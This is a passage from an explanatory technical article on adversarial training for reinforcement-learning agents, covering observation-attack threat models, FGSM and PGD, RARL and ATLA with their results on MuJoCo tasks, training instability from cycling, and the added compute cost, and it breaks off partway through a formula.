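# Adversarial training for reinforcement learning agents: what co-training an attacker costs and how to reduce it

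## Agents, attackers and threat models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by acting. After each action, a simulator or the physical world returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Most modern agents are neural networks, and a tiny, well-chosen change to their input can produce a very different output, a weakness researchers first found in image classifiers. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by setting an attacker against the agent while the agent learns. The strongest attackers also learn, with a reward that rises when the agent fails, so they need their own experience and computation, often as much as the agent does. Much recent work therefore aims to make agents robust without this extra experience and computation.

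### The agent's problem

The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Researchers measure experience in environment steps, with one step per action.

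The return is the sum of rewards along an episode, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. (Tables of results normally leave the discount out and give the plain total per episode.) The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s under the policy, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. As Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, set out, both functions obey a recursion, the Bellman equation. For Q it reads:

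Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step and a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. A critic is a neural network that approximates V or Q. The recursion makes a critic practical to train because a single recorded step supplies r and s′, and training nudges the left side of the equation toward the right side.

Algorithms differ in which recorded steps they can use. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is on-policy, so it learns only from data collected by the current policy. It runs that policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. It then maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−c, 1+c)·A), where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and c is a small constant. The clipping removes the incentive to push ρ far from 1. PPO discards the batch after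 a few passes over it.

DQN (deep Q-network) is an off-policy method that keeps old steps in a replay buffer and trains Q on random samples from it. It has no separate policy network because it takes the action with the highest Q, which works when there are only a few possible actions, as on a game controller. SAC (soft actor-critic) also uses a replay buffer but handles continuous actions such as motor torques. It trains a policy network alongside the critic, with a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random. Reusing old data usually reduces the number of environment steps needed. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that a learned attacker makes this saving harder to achieve, because the attacker learns from the behaviour of one fixed agent while training keeps changing the agent.

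### What the attacker may touch

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. An attacker can alter the agent's observations, or its actions between the policy and the motors. It can also change the physics by pushing the robot or varying mass and friction. In a shared game, the attacker can be an opponent whose moves create situations that the agent handles badly. Some researchers also study corrupted rewards, but Nakanishi and colleagues treat those as a training-time problem because a finished policy no longer uses the reward.

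Observation attacks have the most developed literature on cost, and their notation comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step the environment is in a true state s. The attacker, a function ν, hands the agent a changed state s̃ = ν(s), subject to

‖s̃ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

The agent draws its action from π(· | s̃), but the environment transitions from the true state s. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from GPS readings. An error in the coordinates does not change the car's position, but it may well cause the car to hit a wall.

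The number ε is the perturbation budget. The subscript ∞ means that the limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker can shift all of them by the full ε at once. Some work, such as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead limits the overall length of the change (an L2 budget). This makes the attacker much weaker for the same ε, because under the per-coordinate limit the overall length can reach about 3.3ε with 11 coordinates and about 10.5ε with 111.

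*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) formalizes another difference between observation attacks and attacks by pushes or opponents. If an attacker with a fixed policy pushes the robot, the agent still faces an ordinary Markov decision process with slightly altered dynamics, but if that attacker falsifies observations instead, the process becomes partially observable and the agent must infer the true state from unreliable evidence. Partially observable problems are harder, and solving them well generally requires memory of past observations.

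Attackers differ in what they know about the agent as much as in what they can alter. Gradient attacks need the agent's weights, while training an attack policy requires only running the agent and observing the rewards. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker prepares using only prerecorded safe demonstrations of the task, though it still reads and rewrites the live observation at run time. In adversarial training, the defender controls both the agent and the attacker, so full access is readily available and is also the cautious assumption.

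### Gradient attacks: FGSM and PGD

The simplest way to choose s̃ is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2014. Pick a loss L that rises as the agent does worse, compute its gradient with respect to the observation, and move every coordinate by the whole budget in the direction that raises L:

s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size η. After each step, it clips any coordinate that is more than ε from its true value back to that limit and recomputes the gradient.

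For an agent with a Q critic, a natural loss is −Q(s, π(s̃)), which is highest when the altered observation s̃ leads the agent to choose the action with the lowest value. The first argument is the true state s because the environment is still in that state. An earlier version of the attack used s̃ for both arguments, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that the corrected form succeeds more often.

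An invented example shows how the two procedures can give different results. The observation has two coordinates, the attacker changes them by δ₁ and δ₂, and the budget is ε = 0.1. Suppose the policy outputs the action a = 0.2 + 3δ₁ + δ₂ − 30δ₁δ₂, and the critic's value for this action in the true state is Q = 12 − 10a. The attacker therefore gains by raising a.

| | δ₁ | δ₂ | Action | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
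| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 |
| PGD, step 1 (η = 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 8.75 |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 |
| PGD, step 3 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 6 |
| PGD, step 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 5 |

At the true observation, the action increases with both coordinates, so FGSM adds 0.1 to each, but the product term then cancels most of the effect. After PGD's first small step, the slope along δ₂ has changed sign, so PGD reverses direction along δ₂. Clipping holds δ₁ at 0.1 from the third step on, and the fourth step reaches the worst point in the box. On a real network, PGD can get stuck short of the worst point, and each extra step requires another pass through the network. Neither method uses any environment steps.

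However, both depend on the critic, and a poor critic gives a gradient that doesn't help the attacker. PPO has a further problem because its critic estimates V(s) and takes no action as input. An attacker that minimises V(s̃) finds an observation of a bad situation, but that observation does not necessarily make the agent act badly in its actual situation.

Learned attackers do not rely on the critic left over from the agent's training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for attacks that must be trained before use, and tests with three of them. Robust Sarsa trains a new Q network for the finished agent and follows that network's gradient. SA-RL and PA-AD use reinforcement learning to train an attack policy.

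### The max-min objective

Write J(ν, π) for the expected return when attacker ν disturbs policy π. The agent that adversarial training aims for solves

max over π of min over ν of J(ν, π)

with ν restricted to changes within the budget. The inner minimum is the worst-case return of a policy. For a fixed policy it has a convenient structure: Zhang and colleagues showed that the attacker then faces a Markov decision process of its own, in which its "actions" are the falsified observations and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Under mild conditions an optimal attacker exists, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can go looking for it. Training the two learners in turns, each against a frozen copy of the other, is the direct way to pursue the whole objective.

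Nakanishi and colleagues describe the goal as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the agent nor the attacker gains by changing alone, so the order of max and min does not matter. However, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that some problems have no memoryless policy that is best from every state at once, because protecting one state can lower the value of another. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker gets a return of zero when an attacker misreports the states, while a random policy gets a positive return whatever the attacker does. J averages over starting states, so it can still rank policies, but the ranking may depend on where episodes begin.

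With neural networks, a learned attacker may in practice fall well short of the optimum, which is why the 2021 paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when it describes its own attack. The return measured under attack is therefore an upper estimate of the worst-case return, and a weak attacker makes an agent look more robust than it is.

### Why one bad step matters later

Unlike an image classifier, which handles each picture separately, an agent has to continue from the state its mistake put it in. In the Farama Foundation's version of Hopper, a benchmark in which a one-legged robot hops forward, an episode lasts 1,000 steps by default but ends early if the torso drops too low or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). An attacker that makes the robot fall at step 50 therefore removes the reward from the remaining 950 steps without altering any more observations.

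The perturbation that requires the least effort from the attacker is thus not always the one that changes the action most, and a policy that responds smoothly to small input changes can still be unsafe. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but the wide one is better in fog. Smoothness alone will not make the agent take the detour, because the agent has to weigh what a misstep on the narrow bridge would lead to.

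The gridworld experiment of Zhang and colleagues isolates this second kind of weakness. The agent crosses a grid toward a target worth +1 while avoiding traps worth −1, and the attacker may report any neighbouring cell in place of the agent's true one. The policy is an exact table rather than a neural network, and it reaches the target every time when there is no attacker. The optimal attacker still sends the agent into a trap repeatedly, so the return falls without limit. Under the same attack, a policy with a small memory (a controller with eight internal states) recovers almost the full reward.

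On simulated robots, far-sighted attackers do much more damage than short-sighted ones. An ordinary PPO agent on Ant, a four-legged walker, had a return of 5,687 without attack. An attack through the critic lowered it only to 4,934, and one that pushes the action as far as possible from its usual value, without using a critic, lowered it to 1,759. Robust Sarsa lowered it to 268, roughly the return of an agent that stands still. The trained attack policy lowered it to −872, with the robot walking backwards. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the same attacks lowered the return from 7,117 to 5,761, 1,836, 489 and −660, respectively. Part of the difference comes from tuning, since the researchers tried several hyperparameter settings for both Robust Sarsa and the trained policy and reported the most damaging result for each. But the change from positive to negative returns plausibly comes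 from how far ahead each attacker can plan. Robust Sarsa's critic estimates the future as if the disturbance ended after the current step, while a trained policy can prepare a failure over many steps.

### The benchmark tasks and their budgets

Most of this research uses a few tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, a jointed figure must move forward as fast as it can without wasting effort, and the actions are torques at its joints. Zhang and colleagues measured the returns below in 2021 for PPO agents without any defence, averaged over 50 episodes.

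| Task | Observation dimensions | Action dimensions | Usual ε | Return, no attack | Return, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 636 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.15 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 0.15 | 5,687 | −872 |

The observation dimension affects how much training an attacker needs when it writes the falsified observation directly, because it must choose one number per dimension at every step. In Ant, the attacker chooses 111 numbers per step, while the agent it attacks chooses 8.

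Ant's 111 observation numbers include 84 contact-force readings, six for each of 14 body links, according to the documentation of Gym, the software library that first packaged these tasks. The other 27 are positions and velocities. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, newer releases of the simulator's Python interface reportedly left all the contact forces at zero in version 3 of the task and earlier. Version 4 drops them by default, and version 5 restores all but six, for a total of 105 numbers. Where the forces were stuck at zero, an attacker could still alter 84 inputs that the agent had no reason to learn to use. Results on "Ant" from different years may therefore come from rather different contests between agent and attacker.

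The budgets apply to normalised observations. Where the software rescales each coordinate by its running mean and variance, ε = 0.075 allows a shift of 0.075 standard deviations per coordinate, small enough to pass for sensor noise. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, keep the same values for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d and describe them as common in earlier work. However, they run version 5 of the tasks and note that the older codebases depend on version 2, which is no longer maintained. Zhang and colleagues allowed 0.2 on Ant in their 2020 experiments with another algorithm, DDPG, and 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel on Atari games. The demonstration-guided attack on safe robot controllers sets its limit in raw sensor units. An ε value is therefore hard to interpret without the task, its version and the units.

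## Training the agent and the attacker in turns

Training in turns alternates between two reinforcement learning problems, training either the agent or the attacker while the other stays frozen. Methods that use less compute shorten, replace or drop the attacker's turns.

### RARL: an attacker that pushes the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied the alternating procedure to simulated robots. Their method is now called RARL. They wanted policies that would still work when friction or mass at test time differed from training. Nobody can list every way a simulator might be wrong, so they treated all such errors as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points opposing motion. The attacker is a second policy that applies forces at chosen places on the body, such as the foot in Hopper, or the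 torso and both feet in HalfCheetah.

At every step, each policy receives the true state as input and chooses an action, and the simulator computes the next state from the two actions. The agent receives the reward r and the attacker receives −r. Each round consists of several updates to the agent followed by several updates to the attacker. Every update uses fresh trajectories from the two current policies.

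Pinto and colleagues trained both learners with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), an on-policy forerunner of PPO. They trained 50 agents per task from different random starts and compared them with 50 trained without an attacker. On HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, the RARL agents had a higher average return even when nothing disturbed them at test time. The best single agents differed less. RARL's best agent scored higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from fewer failed runs. The RARL agents also lost less return when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction after training. However, the baseline agents had trained without any disturbance, so the comparison doesn't show how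 much of the gain random pushes would have given.

Some of the learned attacks are easy to interpret. When the agent is balancing a pole on a cart, the attacker waits until the cart is moving fast with the pole upright and then pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go even faster to stay under the pole. A push the other way would do less harm because the agent could slow down.

The procedure is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating training to small unmanned aircraft, with PPO in place of TRPO.

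### Why the best attack is a reinforcement learning problem

An attacker that falsifies observations does not directly change the true state, so RARL's two-player game does not describe it. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process in 2020. It adds to the ordinary process a set B(s) of observations the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. In the benchmark tasks, B(s) is the box of all observations within ε of s.

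When the agent's policy π is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own, because the agent is then just another part of its environment. If the attacker shows s̃ when the true state is s, the probability of reaching s′ is

p̂(s′ | s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a | s̃) p(s′ | s, a)

This depends only on the present state and the attacker's choice, as the Markov property requires. A false observation outside B(s) carries a penalty so large that the best attacker never picks one. The standard theory then applies in full, so the best attacker has no need to randomise, and the agent's return under it satisfies a Bellman equation:

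V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where the second sum runs over next states s′. Zhang and colleagues proved that each pass of this update over all the states shrinks the largest error in V by at least the factor γ. For a problem small enough to write out as a table, repeated passes give the worst-case return of a fixed policy to any accuracy.

A walking robot has no such table, so the attacker must learn from samples. Zhang and colleagues built the SA-RL attack to do this in 2021. A neural network takes the true state s and outputs a shift Δ, and the program clips s + Δ to the budget before showing it to the agent. The program records the state, shift, negated reward and next state, and PPO updates the network from these records.

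### Why there may be no best agent

The agent's problem has fewer guarantees than the attacker's. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is best from every starting state, and it can be stationary (the same rule at every step), Markov (dependent only on the current state) and free of randomness. The three-state example in the 2020 paper shows how all these guarantees can fail under attack.

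The states form a ring, and the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Without an attacker, the best policy leaves state 1 and then stays where it is, which earns a discounted return of 100 from any state. The attacker can report any state to the agent as any other.

| Policy | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
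|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy earns nothing because it stays when it sees one report and moves when it sees another, so the attacker can always show the report that triggers the wrong action. The other three ignore the observation, so the attacker can't change their actions.

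No stationary Markov policy is best from all three states. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as always staying does. To do that, it must always stay, whatever it observes, because the attacker would otherwise show it the observation that sometimes makes it move. But always staying earns 0 from state 1, where the coin flip earns 50. No deterministic stationary Markov policy matches the coin flip from every state.

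If episodes begin equally often in each state, always staying averages 66.7 and beats the coin flip, but the coin flip does better if they all begin in state 1.

### ATLA step by step

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) puts the SA-RL attacker into the training loop. The 2021 algorithm amounts to the following:

```
start the agent π and the attacker ν with random weights
repeat N_iter times:

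    repeat N_π times:                     # agent's turn, ν frozen
        for B environment steps:
            draw Δ from ν(· | s)
            s̃ ← s + Δ, clipped to within ε of s
            draw a from π(· | s̃)
            take action a in the true state s; get r and s′
            store (s̃, a, r, next s̃)
        update π with PPO to raise the sum of r

    repeat N_ν times:                     # attacker's turn, π frozen
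        for B environment steps:
            choose Δ, s̃ and a as above; get r and s′
            store (s, Δ, −r, s′)
        update ν with PPO to raise the sum of −r

return π
```

The attacker stores and learns from true states, but the agent must store and learn from the falsified ones because it acts on those. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the agent's policy and advantage function the true states, which are available in a simulator, made performance worse. Each learner also has its own value network. The attacker is active throughout the agent's turns, so the agent never trains on deliberately clean observations.

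### The settings that matter

**Length of each turn.** In theory, the attacker should train until it is the best response to the frozen agent. Zhang and colleagues instead set N_π = N_ν = 1 in every experiment and did not tune either number. Each turn was one batch of data and one PPO update, so the agent always trained against an attacker that had only partly adapted to it. Schott and colleagues report that practitioners typically give the attacker more updates than the agent. Both learners can also update from the same batch, which saves data but makes each learner's problem change faster. The survey warns that training can become highly unstable if the attacker changes too quickly between rounds.

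**Learning rates and exploration.** PPO implementations often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random so that it keeps trying new actions. ATLA sometimes needed a larger bonus for the agent than ordinary training did, because learning under attack is harder. On Hopper, the coefficient rose from 0 to 0.01. The attacker has its own bonus, and the best coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.003 with no clear pattern across tasks. The attacker's learning rate varied more. It was ten times the agent's for agents with memory on Hopper, but a fifth of the agent's for plain networks on Ant. Applying ATLA to a new task will probably require searching for these values again.

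**Schedule for ε.** Zhang and colleagues fixed one budget per task and describe no schedule. An obvious alternative is to raise ε gradually from zero, so that the agent can learn the task before the attack reaches full strength. This may help because, according to Pinto and colleagues, very large forces bias the agent's experience toward failures and make learning unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) develops a related idea, a curriculum for attackers that apply forces.

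**Plain or recurrent networks.** A plain network receives only the current observation. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) also keeps a summary of earlier observations, so the agent can detect, for example, that a reported position doesn't fit its recent motion. The 2021 experiments compare plain networks with two hidden layers of 64 units against networks with one LSTM layer of 64 units. Memory also complicates the attack, because the agent's actions now depend on its summary as well as the current observation. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker an LSTM too when they tested these agents.

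**The SA regulariser.** Training against an attacker can be combined with a direct penalty on how much the policy's output changes within the budget. The justification is another theorem from 2020, which bounds the return that the best attacker can take away:

loss of return ≤ 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] · R_max · D

R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. D is the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at a true state and at any false state the attacker is allowed to show it, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying D is about 19,800 R_max. Returns lie between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so the bound rules out nothing unless D is below about 0.01, which makes it more useful as a guide for training than as a guarantee.

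For PPO, the penalty is the largest squared change in the average action at each visited state, scaled by the policy's variance and weighted by κ. ATLA's version searches for the worst observation with two noisy gradient steps. Without the noise, the search would never leave the true observation, where it starts, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there.

### The original results

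Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA on the four MuJoCo tasks with the usual budgets. They trained 21 agents for each method and task and attacked all of them with random noise, two gradient attacks and Robust Sarsa. They then trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers, with different hyperparameters, against the agent of median robustness. Each cell below gives the return without attack, followed by the lowest average return under any attack.

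| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| PPO trained under gradient attacks | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| SA regulariser alone (SA-PPO) | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
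| ATLA, plain network | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The full combination has the highest return under attack on every task. Memory without an attacker barely helps, while memory combined with ATLA improves on the plain network in all four tasks. On Ant, where the attacker outputs 111 numbers per step, ATLA alone is nearly useless and most of the improvement comes from the regulariser. On Hopper, the regularised agent was less robust than the ATLA agent even when Zhang and colleagues raised the regulariser's weight κ as far as 1.0, which cut the return without attack to 1,436.

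Some of the margins are too small to be meaningful. On Walker2d, adding the regulariser to ATLA with an LSTM raises the attacked return by 20 points, while the standard deviation between episodes is about 900. These deviations also cover only 50 episodes of a single agent, so they don't measure how much the median agent would differ in a fresh set of runs. The ATLA agents trained for longer than the baselines on every task except Ant, but this probably doesn't explain their advantage over plain PPO, since Zhang and colleagues report that longer ordinary training has no effect on returns under strong attack.

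### Cycling

Alternating training can fail to settle even when each learner responds perfectly to the other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Consider a robot task with the same structure, in which the agent must choose the left or right corridor before it can see which one the attacker has blocked. The agent gets +1 for an open corridor and −1 for a blocked one. Each learner, in its turn, switches to the best response against the other's current choice.

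| Turn | Who trains | Agent goes | Attacker blocks | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | left | right | +1 |
| 1 | attacker | left | left | −1 |
| 2 | agent | right | left | +1 |
| 3 | attacker | right | right | −1 |
| 4 | agent | left | right | +1 |

After four turns, both sides are back where they began. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random with equal probability, which gives the agent an average return of 0 whatever the attacker does, but training in turns never reaches it. An operator who logs the return only at the end of the agent's turns will see a steady +1 and may conclude that training has converged, even though each agent along the way has a worst-case return of −1.

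Small gradient steps do not cure the problem. Let x be the agent's probability of going left minus its probability of going right, and let y be the same difference for the attacker's block. The agent's expected return is −xy. With step size η, the two turns are

x ← x − ηy, then y ← y + ηx

where the second update uses the new x. A little algebra shows that x² + y² − ηxy keeps exactly the same value after every round. The pair therefore circles the solution at (0, 0) and never closes in on it. If both learners instead update at the same moment from the old values, x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² each time. At η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution doubles in about 70 updates, until the probabilities hit their limits.

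The same behaviour occurs in other games. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that in two-player zero-sum games, gradient learners that update in turns stay at roughly the same distance from the equilibrium and cycle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that under a broad family of learning rules, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

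It is less clear how far this applies to robots. In matching pennies, alternating training cycles because every defence against one attack leaves the agent open to the other. If one policy can cope with both attacks, as a low and stable gait might, the alternation can settle on it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) lists several classes of games in which alternating best responses converge, but notes that robustness games need not belong to them. According to the review in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), RARL can be unstable even when the dynamics are linear and the cost quadratic, which is about the simplest setting in control theory.

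Zhang and colleagues say that ATLA reliably converged in all their environments, but the returns at their own checkpoints look less steady than that. The table shows these returns for the full combination (LSTM and SA regulariser) during training on two tasks, both without attack and under Robust Sarsa.

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no attack | 3,440 | 1,161 | 3,013 | 3,569 | 3,291 |
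| Hopper, Robust Sarsa | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
| Walker2d, no attack | 989 | 3,506 | 2,203 | 3,803 | 3,842 |
| Walker2d, Robust Sarsa | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |

Return under attack trends upward during training, but on Hopper the final agent gets about 30% less return under attack than the agent saved 80% of the way through. Five checkpoints are too few to distinguish cycling from ordinary noise, which is large in reinforcement learning.

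*No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) describes two diagnostics for a contest between an eavesdropper on a quantum communication link and a detector. The first is the lag-one autocorrelation, which measures whether a high value tends to be followed by another high value or by a low one. It is strongly negative for a true back-and-forth oscillation and near zero for independent fluctuations. The second is a control experiment that freezes one player, retrains the other against it several times, and compares the spread of the results with the swings between rounds. If the two are about equal, retraining noise alone could explain the swings. Both checks would work for ATLA, though the control requires several extra training runs.

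### An attacker too strong too early

An untrained agent on Hopper falls over within a few steps. If an attacker makes it fall even sooner, the agent collects hardly any experience of hopping, so training has little good behavior to reinforce. This failure is easy to spot because the agent's return stays near zero even without an attack.

The 2020 paper reports a drastic loss of performance, though it used gradient attacks instead of a learned attacker. On Hopper, ordinary PPO reached a return of 3,168. Evaluated without attack, the agent trained with the attack active in half of all steps reached 174, and the one trained with it always active reached 6. On Walker2d, the corresponding returns were 4,620, −11 and −113. In the same group's 2021 experiments, however, PPO agents trained under gradient attacks with the same budgets reached 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d. These agents were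 no more robust than plain PPO. The collapse in the 2020 paper therefore probably depends on implementation details as well as the strength of the attack.

Pinto and colleagues note that in the extreme case, an unreasonably strong attacker always prevents the agent from doing the task. Every policy then scores about equally badly, and the agent has nothing to learn from. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) observes that most earlier methods assume someone has tuned the attacker's limits well, and tries to train useful agents even when the attacker can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

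### An agent fitted to one attacker

The opposite failure, in which the agent learns to resist only its current attacker, is harder to notice because the training curves look good. Pinto and colleagues warned that an agent could overfit to a fixed attacker's particular actions, so their attacker keeps learning. This only partly solves the problem. The agent still trains against one attacker at a time, and PPO discards old data, so nothing preserves the agent's defences against earlier attackers. Later methods keep a population of attackers for this reason.

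The 2021 results are weak evidence that agents also adapt to a type of attack. SA-RL, the kind of attacker that ATLA trains against, was usually the most damaging attack in the tests. Robust Sarsa did more damage in only one of the 16 combinations of task and method that did not use ATLA, but in four of the 12 that did, two on Walker2d and two on HalfCheetah. The numbers are small, and SA-RL may have trained poorly in those four cases, but the pattern is what one would expect if ATLA agents had learned to resist SA-RL in particular.

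Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, report a more visible sign in a Walker2d agent trained with PA-ATLA, a variant of ATLA whose attacker chooses a target action for the agent. The robot has two legs, but the agent learned to hop on one. It still earned a high return under attack. Liang and colleagues call the gait counter-intuitive and suggest it may indicate some overfitting to a specific attacker. Their own agent lowers its body instead, which looks more like what a person would do on unsteady ground.

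They were promoting a competing method, WocaR-RL, and had an interest in showing PA-ATLA at its oddest. They do have some connection to PA-ATLA, since their paper credits it to "Sun et al." and lists Yanchao Sun as an author. A strange gait is also weak evidence by itself, because hopping could be a sound way to cope with unreliable sensors. Testing this would require freezing the hopping agent and training several kinds of new attackers against it.

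## Counting what the attacker costs

Liang and colleagues write that co-training doubles both the computation and the environment steps, and Nakanishi and colleagues also describe the sample size as doubled. Doubling is correct for ATLA under one way of counting. But the published figures for co-training range from no extra steps to eleven times as many, depending on the task, the algorithm and whose steps the researchers count. Running time does not increase in proportion to environment steps, because other parts of training also take time.

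### Five separate costs

An environment step takes a fraction of a millisecond in a fast simulator. On a real robot, it takes as long as the movement and causes wear.

Network updates need to be counted separately from steps because algorithms differ in how many updates they make per step. With common settings, PPO collects 2,048 steps and goes over them ten times in groups of 64, which makes 320 updates, or about one for every six steps. SAC usually makes one update per step. A SAC agent that learns a task in 500,000 steps therefore makes about 500,000 updates, which is 60% more than the 312,500 or so made by a PPO agent that needs four times as many steps.

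Some attacks also require a gradient computation each time they act. ATLA's attacker does not, but PA-ATLA uses an FGSM step through the agent's network to find an observation that pushes the agent towards the attacker's target action. This adds one gradient computation per environment step, during both the agent's and the attacker's turns. Defences without a learned attacker avoid this but require other computations, such as bounds on the policy's output.

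Each extra network takes up memory and has to be updated. ATLA adds two, a policy and a value network for the attacker. WocaR-RL, by Liang and colleagues, adds one network to PPO because it replaces the attacker with a critic that predicts worst-case return. Its DQN version trains three Q networks, while ordinary DQN trains one. The networks for the MuJoCo tasks are so small that memory hardly matters, but it would matter for an agent with a large network.

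Hyperparameter search multiplies all the other costs. Andam and colleagues list the grids they searched for each method, which makes it possible to estimate by how much. For the agent alone they tried three learning rates and two entropy coefficients, or six combinations if the policy and value networks share a learning rate. ATLA's attacker brings its own three learning rates and two entropy coefficients, plus a choice between two ways of keeping its output within the budget, so the grid grows twelvefold. (The printed list of attacker learning rates contains 0.0001 twice. The count assumes that one of them is a misprint for a third value.)

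| Method | Extra environment steps | Extra networks | Extra calculations | Growth of the search grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | attacker's turns | 2 | attacker's updates | ×12 |
| PA-ATLA | attacker's turns | 2 | attacker's updates, one gradient per attack | ×6 |
| SA regulariser | none | none | bounds or a gradient search at each update | ×4 |
| RADIAL | none | none | bounds at each update | ×4 |
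| WocaR-RL | none | 1 | bounds, gradient searches, critic updates | ×6 |

RADIAL is a defence that trains the policy on a pessimistic version of its usual loss. The last column depends on what one group chose to tune, and another group might tune more or less. Where a grid can be read in more than one way, the column uses the smallest size. If every network has its own learning rate, ATLA's factor rises to 36 and WocaR-RL's to 18.

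### Formulas for steps and running time

For ATLA, with N_π agent batches and N_ν attacker batches of equal size per iteration, dividing the total number of steps by the agent's share gives

step ratio = 1 + (attacker steps / agent steps) = 1 + N_ν / N_π

Zhang and colleagues use one batch each for the agent and the attacker, so the ratio of total batches to the agent's batches is 2. If the attacker gets three batches for each of the agent's, the ratio is 4.

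This ratio compares a run with the agent's own part of it. A comparison with ordinary training needs a second factor, because an agent may learn more slowly under attack. If ordinary training takes n₀ steps and the agent's turns in co-training take n, then

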